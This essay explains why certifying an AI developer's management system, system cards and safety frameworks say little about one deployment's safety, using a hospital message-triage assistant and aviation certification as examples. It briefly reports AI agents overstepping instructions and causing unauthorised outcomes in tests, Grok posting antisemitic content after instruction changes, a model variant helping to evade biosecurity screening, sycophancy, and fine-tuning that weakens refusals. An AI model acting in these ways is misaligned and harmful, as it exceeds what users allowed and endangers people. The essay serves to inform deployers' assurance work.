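# Why certifying an AI developer's processes says little about the safety of a particular deployment

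## What a certificate is issued for: an organisation, a product or a use

A certificate is an independent body's written assurance that something meets published requirements. Buyers in manufacturing, medicine and aviation have relied on certificates for decades, mainly because they can seldom inspect a supplier's work themselves. Companies that train AI models now seek them too, and some hold certificates for how they manage their work. The largest also publish test results and safety policies. An organisation that builds a system on one of these models has to judge how much of this assurance applies to that system.

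A developer is a company that trains a model and offers it to others. A deployer is an organisation that uses the model for a particular task, and sometimes one organisation is both. A deployment is one AI system in use, doing a given task for given people. It includes a particular version of a model and everything the deployer has set around it, and it is what patients, customers or employees encounter. Every certificate has an object, which is the thing the certifier makes its statement about. When the object is the developer's organisation, drawing a conclusion about the safety of one deployment takes further reasoning, and that reasoning can be wrong.

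### The parts of a certificate

Every certificate is the result of conformity assessment. *Conformity assessment* (2020), the official vocabulary published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines this as demonstrating that an object fulfils specified requirements. A specified requirement is a need or expectation that someone has stated, in detail or in general terms. The object can be almost anything, including a product, a design, a service, a person, a claim, an organisation, or a combination of these.

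An assessment can also consider a use. The vocabulary defines validation as confirming that a claim is plausible for a specific intended use, whereas verification confirms that a claim about past events or results is true. A supplier's test record may therefore pass verification even if nobody has checked whether the product suits a particular buyer's intended use.

Whether an assessment counts as certification also depends on who does it. A supplier that attests to its own product makes a declaration, and a purchaser that checks a product it intends to buy carries out a second-party assessment. Only attestation by a third party that is independent of the supplier and has no user's interest in the object is called certification. ISO/IEC note that even a third party's statement is not by itself a legal guarantee.

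ISO writes standards such as ISO 9001, its general quality management standard, but it does not issue certificates, so nobody can be "certified by ISO". Separate companies, known as certification bodies, audit the client and decide whether it meets the standard. An accreditation body, usually a national one, may assess the certification body's competence and impartiality. Accreditation is not compulsory, and ISO cautions that a certification body without it is not necessarily a bad one.

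IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 8* (2016), a set of slides from an American accreditation body, lists what a certifier of management systems must put on a certificate: the client's name and location, the standard and its edition, the effective and expiry dates, an identification code, the certifier's name, and the scope. The scope statement, which deserves the closest reading, lists the activities, products and services that the certificate covers at each site. A company may well have submitted only one office or one line of business for audit, and it is not allowed to suggest that the certificate covers anything more.

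Between the two dates the certifier repeats some of its checks, a process called surveillance, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the client no longer meets the standard. The client must report certain changes without delay. IAS's examples cover changes of ownership, key managers, address and scope of operations, and major changes to the management system and its processes, but not new versions of a product.

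On request, the certifier will confirm whether a certificate is valid, for which standard, and with what scope. It keeps nearly everything else it learned during the audit confidential unless the client agrees to release it. A buyer who wants to know what the auditors looked at, or what problems they found, has to ask the supplier.

### Certifying a management system and certifying a product

A management system is the set of policies, procedures, responsibilities and checks through which an organisation runs its work. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets requirements for the competence, consistency and impartiality of the bodies that certify such systems (ISO/IEC, 2015). According to *Conformity assessment requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of management systems*, a page from BSI, the British standards body, certification under ISO/IEC 17021-1 demonstrates that the system conforms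 to the requirements set for it, that it can consistently achieve the organisation's own stated policy and objectives, and that the organisation has put it into effect.

Product certifiers work to a different standard, ISO/IEC 17065, and certify the thing supplied. "Product" can also be read as "process" or "service", according to BSI's (2013) introduction to the companion guide to product certification schemes. Software that customers use over the internet could therefore receive a product certificate, provided that someone had written requirements for it and a certifier had assessed it against them.

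An ISO 9001 auditor visiting a kettle manufacturer asks whether the company has worked out which safety rules apply to kettles, controls its production line, and traces the cause when a kettle comes back faulty. A product certifier asks whether a particular model of kettle meets the electrical safety standard. If the company does well on the auditor's questions, its kettles are more likely to meet that standard, and the bodies that oversee management system certification expect this effect. *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, published by ISO and the International Accreditation Forum (the accreditors' world association until Global Accreditation Cooperation took over its role), says that a certified organisation "consistently provides products that meet customer and applicable statutory and regulatory requirements". The customer requirements may be written in a contract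 or follow from common practice in the industry.

A management system certificate therefore has some bearing on products, but the same statement also sets out its limits. ISO 9001 sets requirements for an organisation's quality management system, "not for its products". Certification does not necessarily ensure that every product will conform, and it does not imply that a product is superior or certified to any standard. IAF and ISO take the same position on food, where the stakes are closer to those of medicine. According to their *Expected outcomes for certification to ISO 22000*, a company with a certified food safety management system may still have to recall its products, and the certificate does not prove that an accredited certifier has verified full compliance with the law.

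These limits inform customers and also bind certified companies. As IAS sets it out, clause 8.3 of ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certifiers to keep management system marks off products, product packaging and laboratory test reports, and to prevent any other use that a reader might take to mean that the product conforms. A written statement on packaging is allowed if it names the certified company, the type of management system, the standard and the certifier, and in no way implies that the product, process or service is certified. The certifier must also use an enforceable contract to stop its client from implying this on the internet, in brochures or in advertising. If a client does so anyway, the remedies range from a request for correction to withdrawal of the certificate and legal action.

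*Product References Primary Packaging* (2017), from the association of accreditors European Accreditation, classes a milk bottle as packaging, so the permitted statement may appear on it as long as it refers to the management system and not to the milk. The certification mark may not appear there. Bureau Veritas, a large certification company, tells its clients that a management system mark may go on vehicles, brochures and transport cartons but never on the product or its retail packaging, where a product certification mark is allowed. Such detailed rules are probably needed because buyers tend to mistake one kind of certificate for the other.

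### Four approvals behind one flight

In United States commercial aviation, the law separates the objects of certification. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues separate approvals for the design, the manufacturing, the individual aircraft and the airline. *Type certificates, production certificates, airworthiness certificates, and design and production organization certificates* (2019), a section of the United States Code, is the statutory basis for the first three, and the next section covers airlines.

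| Approval | Object | What the FAA must find |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | A design | The aircraft is properly designed and manufactured, performs properly and meets minimum standards |
| Production certificate | A manufacturer, for listed models | The copies it makes will conform to the type certificate |
| Airworthiness certificate | One aircraft | This aircraft conforms to its type certificate and is in condition for safe operation |
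| Air carrier operating certificate | An airline | The airline has adequate equipment and is able to operate safely under the rules |

Approval of one design does not cover the next variant. Boeing had been building 737s for more than half a century when it finished developing the 737-10, the largest version of the 737 Max, but it could not deliver one to an airline until the FAA had certified that variant. Holloway (2026) reported in *FAA certifies Boeing 737-10, clearing way for deliveries* that the approval came in October 2026 after years of delay.

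The production certificate is the closest equivalent to a management system certificate. The eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, the current federal rules, requires a manufacturer to have a written quality system with procedures for controlling suppliers, auditing itself, correcting the causes of defects and dealing with reports of failures in service. An ISO 9001 auditor would recognise most of it. But the FAA ties this approval to particular designs. Each production certificate comes with a record of every model the holder may manufacture, and the holder must apply for an amendment to add another. The manufacturer must flight-test each aircraft it produces, except those it exports unassembled. It must also tell the FAA immediately about any change to the quality system that may affect the inspection, conformity or airworthiness of the product, a stricter duty than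 reporting a change of address or senior managers.

A new aircraft built under a production certificate, which approves the manufacturer, is entitled to its own airworthiness certificate "without further showing", in the words of the eCFR, although the FAA may still inspect it. Process approval can therefore sometimes stand in for a check of the individual item. This works here because the FAA has already approved the design, so the factory only has to copy it faithfully, and because the required procedures include a test of every aircraft. The airworthiness certificate remains effective only while the owner maintains and alters the aircraft according to the rules.

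The airline's certification comes closest to covering a use. An airline flying scheduled domestic services needs operations specifications as well as an operating certificate. Under the eCFR rules for air carriers, these specifications list the type, registration and serial number of each aircraft, the airports, the kinds of operation, and the limits on routes and areas. The airline may not use an unlisted aircraft or airport, however sound the aircraft is. The FAA also treated the aircraft and the airline's use of it separately when it prepared to return the 737 Max to service after two crashes had grounded it. It undertook to review each newly built aircraft in person and, separately, to approve US airlines' training programmes.

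The FAA had long let Boeing's own staff issue airworthiness certificates on its behalf. FlightGlobal reported that the agency withdrew that authority for the 737 Max in November 2019 and for the 787 in February 2022. From September 2025, the FAA and Boeing issued the certificates in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). Funk (2026) wrote in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that the two were reaching similar findings, and in July 2026 the FAA handed the task back to Boeing in full. Boeing regained the right to make these findings because its production record had improved, but each aircraft still needs its own finding.

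A finding about an individual item can also be wrong. In January 2024 a panel came off an Alaska Airlines 737 Max in mid-flight. The FAA had by then controlled the approval of every new 737 Max for more than four years. After the accident, the regulator turned its attention to the factory. Funk recounts that it limited production to 38 of the jets a month and raised the limit only gradually, to 47 by the summer of 2026. The FAA needs its authority over the manufacturer to discover that a production line has been skipping steps, because inspecting a finished aircraft is a poor way to find out.

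### A hospital and its assistant

In this invented example, a hospital receives several hundred messages a day from patients through its website. Its software team builds an assistant on a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available), which the hospital rents from the developer over the internet. The assistant reads each message, looks up the patient's record, drafts a reply for a nurse to check, and marks the message urgent or routine. Nurses open urgent messages within the hour, while routine ones can wait until the next working day.

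The hospital's greatest fear is that the assistant will mark an urgent message as routine. Suppose a woman who had a hip replaced ten days ago writes on a Friday evening. Most of her message is about renewing a prescription, but in the last line she mentions that her calf is swollen and she gets out of breath on the stairs. A nurse would think at once of a blood clot that has travelled to the lungs. If the assistant marks the message as routine, nobody will read it before Monday.

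In the terms set out above, the hospital is the deployer, and the deployment is the assistant as used in this hospital, with its patients and nurses. The developer holds a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international management system standard for AI. An accredited certification body issued the certificate, which is valid for two more years and has a scope statement covering the development and provision of the company's models. The hospital's purchasing department has checked these details and filed a copy. What can the hospital learn from the certificate about the chance that its assistant will mark an urgent message as routine?

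## What AI developers' certificates, model cards and safety frameworks assert

Besides certificates, developers of frontier models publish system cards, which report how a model behaved in tests, and safety frameworks, which set out what the developer will do if a model acquires dangerous abilities. Some American states and the European Union now require developers to do some of this. Before relying on any of these documents, a hospital choosing a model needs to know who is making the claim, what it is about, what date it holds for, who has checked it and what it leaves out.

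### The management system standard for AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the management system approach to organisations that develop, provide or use AI. Its requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. The organisation has to decide what its management system will cover (clause 4), make senior managers responsible for it (5), plan how to assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people (6), and provide staff, skills and records (7). It then has to carry out those plans (8), check the results through internal audits and management reviews (9), and correct what went wrong (10). None of these clauses sets a maximum error rate or names a test that a model must pass.

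Annex A adds 38 controls, which are specific measures for managing AI risks. 365agents' *ISO/IEC 42001*, a help page from a company that sells AI voice agents, lists the nine groups: policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the life cycle of AI systems, data, information for interested parties, use of AI systems, and relations with customers and other third parties. One control requires the organisation to define and document how it will verify and validate its AI systems, including the criteria, which it chooses itself.

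The developer also chooses which controls to apply, and may add its own. It lists the controls it considers necessary in a document called the statement of applicability, with its reasons for including or excluding each one. Two certified developers can therefore test their models in quite different ways. Google Cloud tells its customers in *ISO/IEC 42001* that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". A customer who wants to know what a certificate means in practice should probably ask for the statement of applicability first.

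According to AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, even a newly formed company that is not yet fully operational may be able to obtain a certificate if it can show that the right procedures, policies and governance structures are in place. Such a company might have no customers, so the certificate cannot attest to how well its AI serves them.

Since July 2025, ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), usually known as ISO/IEC 42006, has added to the general rules for certifiers. Audit teams need technical knowledge of AI, and an annex governs how much time they must spend. A certifier may not advise its certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, or carry out their internal audits under any name. These rules make it more likely that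 a certified management system meets the standard it is certified against.

The rules for certifiers in ISO/IEC 42006 do not widen what an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate claims. Certifiers must have insurance or an equivalent, but a note explains that this "is not product liability". It covers only damage that arises when an organisation breaches its obligations by failing to comply with ISO/IEC 42001. The introduction to ISO/IEC 42006 describes how certification can go further. A product certifier working under ISO/IEC 17065 can use the management system certificate as one of its inputs, to avoid testing the same thing twice.

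### Who holds the certificate, and for what

Several of the largest AI companies hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, with different kinds of scope. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* describes a management system that covers "consumer and business AI products and models" in the company's roles as AI producer and AI provider. Google's certificate covers its cloud platform, its Workspace office software and the Gemini app. Microsoft lists Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, and a separate announcement adds Security Copilot and Azure AI Foundry Models, through which customers rent models.

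Anthropic's public statements are less specific. Anthropic (2025) announced that Schellman Compliance, an accredited certification body, had certified its AI management system, and described this as independent validation that it had a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. The announcement names no model or product covered by the certificate. Anthropic's help page lists the certificate among the credentials for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API for developers, and links to another page for consumer products. Cloud Security Alliance's public *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) names only the company. Anthropic makes the certificate available through its online trust centre, where the hospital would need to read the scope statement.

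It can be hard to find out whether a certificate covers a particular product, even when the company publishes a list. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) is a table of products and the audit programmes that cover them. It shows that the platform for renting models falls within OpenAI's information security certificate, ISO/IEC 27001, but it has no column for ISO/IEC 42001.

Manfra (2024) announced Google Cloud's certificate in December 2024, and Anthropic's followed in January 2025. Both companies have since replaced the models they were selling then. The certificates can properly remain valid through such changes, but a hospital that rents a model released in November 2026 should not assume that an auditor has examined that model.

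Certifiers sometimes state these limits in the small print. The ISO 9001 certificate that EY CertifyPoint (2026) reissued to Google in July covers only software development, deployment and customer support for enterprise customers of two product areas. Because its assessment relied on samples, the certifier disclaims "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization" and does not authorise Google to label products or services with the certificate. Google's certificate for AI may be worded differently, but auditors of AI management systems also work from samples.

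### System cards

Developers report the test results for their own models in documents that grew out of the much shorter model card. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that anyone releasing a trained model should publish a model card with it, stating its intended uses, the uses it was unsuited to, and how well it performed for different groups of people and in different conditions. One of their examples was a model that detected smiles in photographs, which its makers could test on that one task. Frontier models have many uses, and developers now publish long system cards that report many kinds of test.

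OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026, when it released the model. The card covers tests of harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals), prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads), health advice, honesty and office work. OpenAI ran many of the tests without the filters and other safeguards used in ordinary deployment, to see whether the model itself behaves well. It ran others with safeguards on, including those for users under 18. OpenAI chose many of the test cases for their difficulty and warns that the error rates do not represent average use. A customer's error rate could be lower or higher than the card's.

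One set of results shows how much the configuration can matter. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplace software, such as email and sales applications, where ambiguous instructions gave them opportunities to do damage. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to stop and ask the user. The policy cut the share of tasks with a harmful or unauthorised outcome from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. OpenAI's users get the policy by default. A hospital that writes its own instructions for its own application has a third configuration, for which the card gives no figure.

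The health results are the most relevant to the hospital's concern. HealthBench Professional is a public test of how well models answer clinicians' questions. Astra scored 64.7 after an adjustment for answer length, the highest of the five models compared. This is good evidence that Astra can identify the warning signs of a blood clot after surgery, but weaker evidence that the hospital's assistant would detect them in the last line of a message about a prescription. A developer's own test settings can also be wrong. OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench scores 19 days after publication because it had misconfigured the original runs.

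OpenAI acknowledges the limits of its tests of Astra. The model did not try to attack the decoy targets that OpenAI had planted in a set of very hard hacking problems, but OpenAI cautions that this does not establish that it will respect every boundary in real use. OpenAI also simulated Astra doing more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff's work, and counted about half as many signs of more serious misbehaviour as with the previous model. This is probably the most realistic test in the card, but OpenAI treats the result mainly as evidence about its internal use of the model, since customers' work differs from its staff's.

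OpenAI ran further tests when it built a new product, dots, on Astra. Dots are agents that run continuously, with their own computer, email and other tools. In an appendix added on 29 September, OpenAI reports repeating some of its alignment tests in the software that dots use, with a confirmation policy written for them. Most results were similar, but new tests of long sequences of work found a problem that the earlier tests had not looked for. When the number of tasks between the first and the last rose from five to ten, the share of runs in which the agent moderately overstepped its instructions rose from 8.6% to 19.7%. OpenAI observed no severe cases. Although the model had not changed, OpenAI still thought that its results for the model needed supplementing before launch. The same reasoning applies to a hospital's assistant, for which the developer has run no tests.

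A system card can also cover more than one configuration. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as a single model released with two levels of safeguards. Fable, which is for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next version, and organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A hospital with a research laboratory might use both, and it would have to check which results apply to each.

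A developer may use different amounts of computation to test a model's safety and its capabilities. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it measures safety at the lowest reasoning settings, which account for most use, and capabilities at the highest, to find the upper limit. Both sets of results are less direct evidence about a deployment that uses a setting in between.

Outside testers check some of this. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, a research organisation, both contributed alignment evaluations to the Astra card. SecureBio, which works on preventing biological disasters, examined the next major version before its release. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes tests of several variants with the same underlying model and different safeguards. One early variant, with the external biological filters switched off,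 rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused all such requests. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout. The outside check led to an improvement within three weeks, but SecureBio was testing for biological misuse in configurations that OpenAI had supplied.

All these results also go out of date quickly. OpenAI followed the Astra card with *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October, the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for a model called GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. Including the Astra card, OpenAI released four publications in eleven weeks, and a deployer has to find the one that matches the version it is running.

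### Safety frameworks

AI developers' safety frameworks include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Under such a framework, the developer usually defines a level of capability at which a model could contribute to severe harm, tests whether its model has reached that level, and, if it has, puts specified safeguards in place before release.

OpenAI used this procedure in September for GPT-6 Sol, a less capable model than Astra. For biological and chemical weapons, the procedure has two levels, High and Critical, with four tests for each. Sol passed the High threshold on a test of solving problems in virology experiments (50.6% against a threshold of 31%) and on one other test. It fell just short on the third and well short on the fourth. It met none of the Critical thresholds. OpenAI still treated Sol as High, using the results to inform its judgement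 rather than applying the thresholds mechanically.

A High rating requires safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests and adding filters that block what gets through. OpenAI staff describe these in an internal report, and the public sees a summary. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then makes a recommendation. Outsiders contribute test results, but the company's leaders decide whether the safeguards are sufficient for launch, and the company wants to sell the model.

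Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The framework therefore required safeguards even for use inside OpenAI. The company encrypted saved copies of the model and monitored its work, with staff on call to stop it. OpenAI also varied customers' access by type of user. Before the release, it said that advanced cybersecurity work would at first be available only to a group of testers, and later through a programme for defenders.

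It makes sense for such a decision to concern a model or a class of release. If the danger is that someone will use a model for a major cyberattack, the most important factors are what the model can do and who can access it. The developer controls access and the central filters, and it would learn little more about this danger by inspecting thousands of customers' applications.

A rating also applies to a particular version of a model. In September, OpenAI judged GPT-6 Sol to be below Critical for cybersecurity. By November its successor, GPT-6.2 Sol, was rated Critical, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). In a third category, the ability to speed up AI research, GPT-6.2 Astra was rated High and GPT-6.2 Sol, released the same day, was rated below High.

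None of these categories covers missing a blood clot. A model's risk rating does not show how well it sorts patients' messages. In September, Astra had both OpenAI's highest cybersecurity risk rating and its best score on HealthBench Professional. The hospital still has some interest in the framework, since it would not want its supplier's model to cause a disaster elsewhere, but that is a separate question from whether the assistant is safe for the hospital's patients.

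### What American states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework for managing catastrophic risk, which was previously voluntary. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish its intended uses, any general restrictions on its use, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A buyer can trust a published framework more when the developer faces penalties for misdescribing it.

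But the law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. An assistant that delayed one patient's treatment would fall far below this threshold, so the developer could comply fully without having considered the hospital's problem.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). These audits should supply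 some of the outside scrutiny that safety frameworks now lack. But they will still examine the developer, as they would under researchers' more ambitious proposals for auditing whole AI companies.

### Models and systems in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets different duties for general-purpose models and for systems built for a particular purpose. The duties of a general-purpose model's supplier all concern the model. The supplier must keep technical documentation on it and give businesses that build on it enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. For the most capable models, the supplier must also test for and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission can carry out its own evaluations of a model.

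Other rules apply to high-risk systems, which include AI used for recruitment, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. For these, the Act requires a quality management system, under Article 17, and technical documentation describing each AI system's intended purpose, version, design, data, test results and arrangements for human oversight. The company responsible must show that the AI system meets the requirements before selling it or putting it to use. Under the Act, good management of the organisation cannot replace this evidence about the system.

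These duties fall on the system's "provider", who need not be the developer of the model inside it. A European hospital that built an assistant for its own use to sort patients' messages would probably be the provider if the sorting counted as emergency triage, which is not obvious. It would then need its own quality management system and technical documentation. Organisations that only use a high-risk system have fewer duties under the Act.

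European standards bodies have been drafting a standard for the quality management system that Article 17 requires. Modulos' *Your ISO 42001 Certification Won't Make Your AI System Compliant* (2026) explains how the draft, prEN 18286, differs from ISO/IEC 42001. Organisations following the draft would record which legal requirements apply to each AI system and how they meet them. They would have procedures for reporting serious incidents, in as little as two days if critical infrastructure is disrupted, and would plan for changes such as retraining. They would also assess their suppliers, including the supplier of any model they build on, against written criteria. A developer's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could reasonably be part of that assessment.

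Modulos sells help with compliance, so it has an interest in telling certified companies they need something more. But its main point is sound, and AIQI Consortium also distinguishes between a standard for organisational practices and a law aimed at individual AI systems. In February 2026 the draft standard was at the enquiry stage, when national bodies comment and vote. If the EU's Official Journal cites the finished standard, authorities will presume that an organisation following it meets Article 17. That presumption would cover only the management system, so the provider would still have to show that each AI system is accurate, robust and secure enough.

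The EU has since moved the August 2026 deadline that Modulos urged companies to prepare for. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), the duties for high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of products already under EU safety law, such as machinery and medical devices. Until then, the hospital's supplier can offer a certificate, a system card and a safety framework, but nobody has to produce the one document in the table below that concerns a system built for a stated purpose.

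| Document | Who makes the claim | Object | As of when | Who checks it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Certification body | The management system, within a stated scope | Issue to expiry, with surveillance audits | The certifier's auditors | How any model or application performs |
| System card | Developer | A model version in the configurations tested | Publication, plus later corrections | Outside testers, on some topics | Customers' own instructions, tools, data and users |
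| Safety framework and release decision | Developer | A model or class of release | The release | The developer; in Illinois, independent auditors from 2028 | Everyday errors, such as a misjudged message |
| EU technical documentation for a high-risk system | The system's provider | One system and its intended purpose | Before sale or use, then kept current | The provider or, for some systems, an outside body | Conditions at each place of use |

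## What a deployment consists of, and how its configuration changes its safety

The developer's documents describe the company, or a model that many customers share. The hospital's assistant differs from other uses of that model because of what the hospital has added. A full description of a deployment covers the model version, the configuration, the users and the task. The configuration consists of the instructions, the tools and permissions, the data sources, the filters, the memory and the human checks.

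### The hospital's nine items

The instructions, often called the system prompt, are text that the deployer writes and the model receives along with each message. Tools are programs the model can use, such as a search of patient records, and permissions limit what it may do with them. Filters are separate programs that block or alter the model's inputs or outputs. Memory is the information the application keeps from one conversation to the next.

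The table fills in the list for the hospital. Each row then changes one item and leaves the other eight as they were.

| Item | In the hospital's assistant | One change | Hazard that appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | A dated version, at a medium reasoning setting | The developer replaces it with a newer version | The new version may judge vague symptoms differently, and the hospital's old test results no longer apply |
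| Instructions | Two pages, including "if in doubt, mark as urgent" | A manager deletes that line because nurses get too many urgent messages | Borderline cases wait until the next working day |
| Tools and permissions | It can read records and save drafts | The hospital lets it send replies | A wrong reply reaches a patient before any nurse has read it |
| Data sources | The patient's full record | The record search stops returning recent operations | The model sees a swollen calf but not the new hip |
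| Filters | One that removes names before text leaves the hospital | The IT department makes it remove dates as well | The model cannot tell that the operation was ten days ago |
| Memory | None | The assistant keeps a summary of each patient's earlier messages | An old note that a patient "worries a lot" leads the model to discount a new symptom |
| Human checks | A nurse reads every message and draft | Nurses check one routine message in ten | Most wrongly sorted messages never reach a nurse |
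| Users | Adult patients | Parents start writing about their children | The model judges a baby's fever by adult standards |
| Task | Sorting messages and drafting replies | The hospital also uses it to rank requests for appointments | Patients who describe their symptoms badly wait longest |

Only the first row describes a change to the model. Several of the others look like improvements, and a manager could approve the stricter privacy filter without realising that it affected medical safety.

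*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) expresses the behaviour of a deployed system as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S is the scaffolding (the prompt, memory, tools, user interface and sources of information) and C is the context (the users, the task and the arrangements for oversight). The paper describes two hypothetical clinical deployments of one model. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns its first answer. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. A test of M alone gives the same result for both.

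This argument is sound, but only measurement can show how much B changes when S and C change. If behaviour hardly varied between configurations, a test of the model would be a good guide to almost every deployment.

### Experiments with instructions and scaffolding

Vishwarupe and colleagues tested this on a small scale. They asked three models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout, 15 questions about medicine, law and technology under four sets of instructions. One set was for a plain chatbot. The others told the model to clarify the question first, to propose a plan and wait for approval, or to help the user check the answer. Two trained coders scored each of the 180 resulting transcripts without knowing which instructions the model had been given. They used a scale from 0 to 2 for several qualities, including verification support, which is how far the answer helps the user check it,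 for example by stating its assumptions.

Twelve of the 15 questions left out details that a careful adviser would need. On these, Opus averaged 0.42 for verification support as a plain chatbot and 2.00, the maximum, when its instructions asked for help with checking. GPT-4o averaged 0.33 under all four sets of instructions. Llama scored highest as a plain chatbot (1.25) and lower with the instructions meant to raise its score (0.50), but the differences between its four averages could be due to chance.

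Each average comes from only 12 answers, so the exact figures don't mean much. The coders also scored text, so the experiment does not show whether real users would have caught more errors. But the contrast between Opus and GPT-4o is large, so a hospital that uses another hospital's tested instructions with a different model may get none of the benefit.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, with a plan registered in advance. Six models answered questions from four published safety tests, which covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Each model answered directly and through three common scaffolds. In the first, the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools. In the second, another copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer. The third,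 called map-reduce, splits a task into smaller questions, has the model answer them separately, and combines the results.

Across 60,112 scored answers, 75.9% were safe when the models answered directly, 75.1% with step-by-step reasoning, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. On average, two of the three scaffolds made almost no difference, and the choice of safety test accounted for about 33 times as much of the variation in results as the choice of scaffold. These figures are evidence against the claim that model tests are useless to a deployer.

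But the effects differed widely between models. With map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6 gave sycophantic answers more often, and its score on that test fell by 16.8 percentage points, while Llama 4's score on the same questions rose by 18.8 points. The average effect was close to zero, so a deployer who knew only the average would have been badly wrong about either model.

Part of the overall fall under map-reduce is a measurement problem, because most of the questions were multiple choice and splitting them up usually left the smaller questions without the answer options. Gringras found that changing a question from multiple choice to open-ended could by itself move a safety score by about 5 to 20 points. In a hospital, though, the same loss of information could injure someone. If the assistant split a long message by topic, the step that processed the sentence about the swollen calf might never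 receive the one about the hip operation.

### Grok's instructions in July 2025

One version of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it began to praise Hitler and post antisemitic remarks, and at one point it called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) includes much of the explanation xAI published a few days later. According to xAI, an update to the software around the model at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July had added old instructions to the ones Grok normally received. They stayed in place for 16 hours, until xAI switched the bot off on X.

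xAI's engineers then ran experiments to find out which lines had done the damage. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and another to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. By xAI's account, these lines led Grok to put earlier posts in a thread ahead of its own values, including when those posts contained hate speech.

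An instruction to match the other person's tone would do little harm in an application that helps customers choose a sofa. It became dangerous on X because some people writing to Grok were extremists and Grok read their posts before replying. The hazard came from the instructions, the data source and the users together.

xAI said that the fault was independent of the language model and that no other service using a Grok model was affected. If so, a test of the model alone would have given the same results on 7 July and 8 July. xAI also described a procedure for testing the whole bot, with its instructions and tools, before releasing changes. That procedure either missed the fault or did not cover this update.

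This is the company's own account, and a stray piece of code was a less embarrassing explanation than some alternatives. Fortune (2025), reporting on Grok's political shift that same week, pointed instead to xAI's rewrite of the main system prompt, which told Grok to assume that viewpoints taken from the media are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate. The accounts disagree about which instructions mattered, but neither involves retraining the model. Part of the problem still lies in the model, because safety training is weak if a few lines of text can override it.

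### When a customer trains the model further

A deployer can also change the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on the deployer's own examples, producing a new model version. The hospital might use several thousand of its nurses' past replies so that the drafts sound more like the nurses.

Fine-tuning a model on ordinary, harmless examples can weaken its safety training. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two general question-and-answer datasets with the safety-related examples removed. They repeated each run five times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the chance elements of training. They gave the models 440 requests that a safe model should refuse. The fine-tuned models complied substantially more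 often than the originals in every case.

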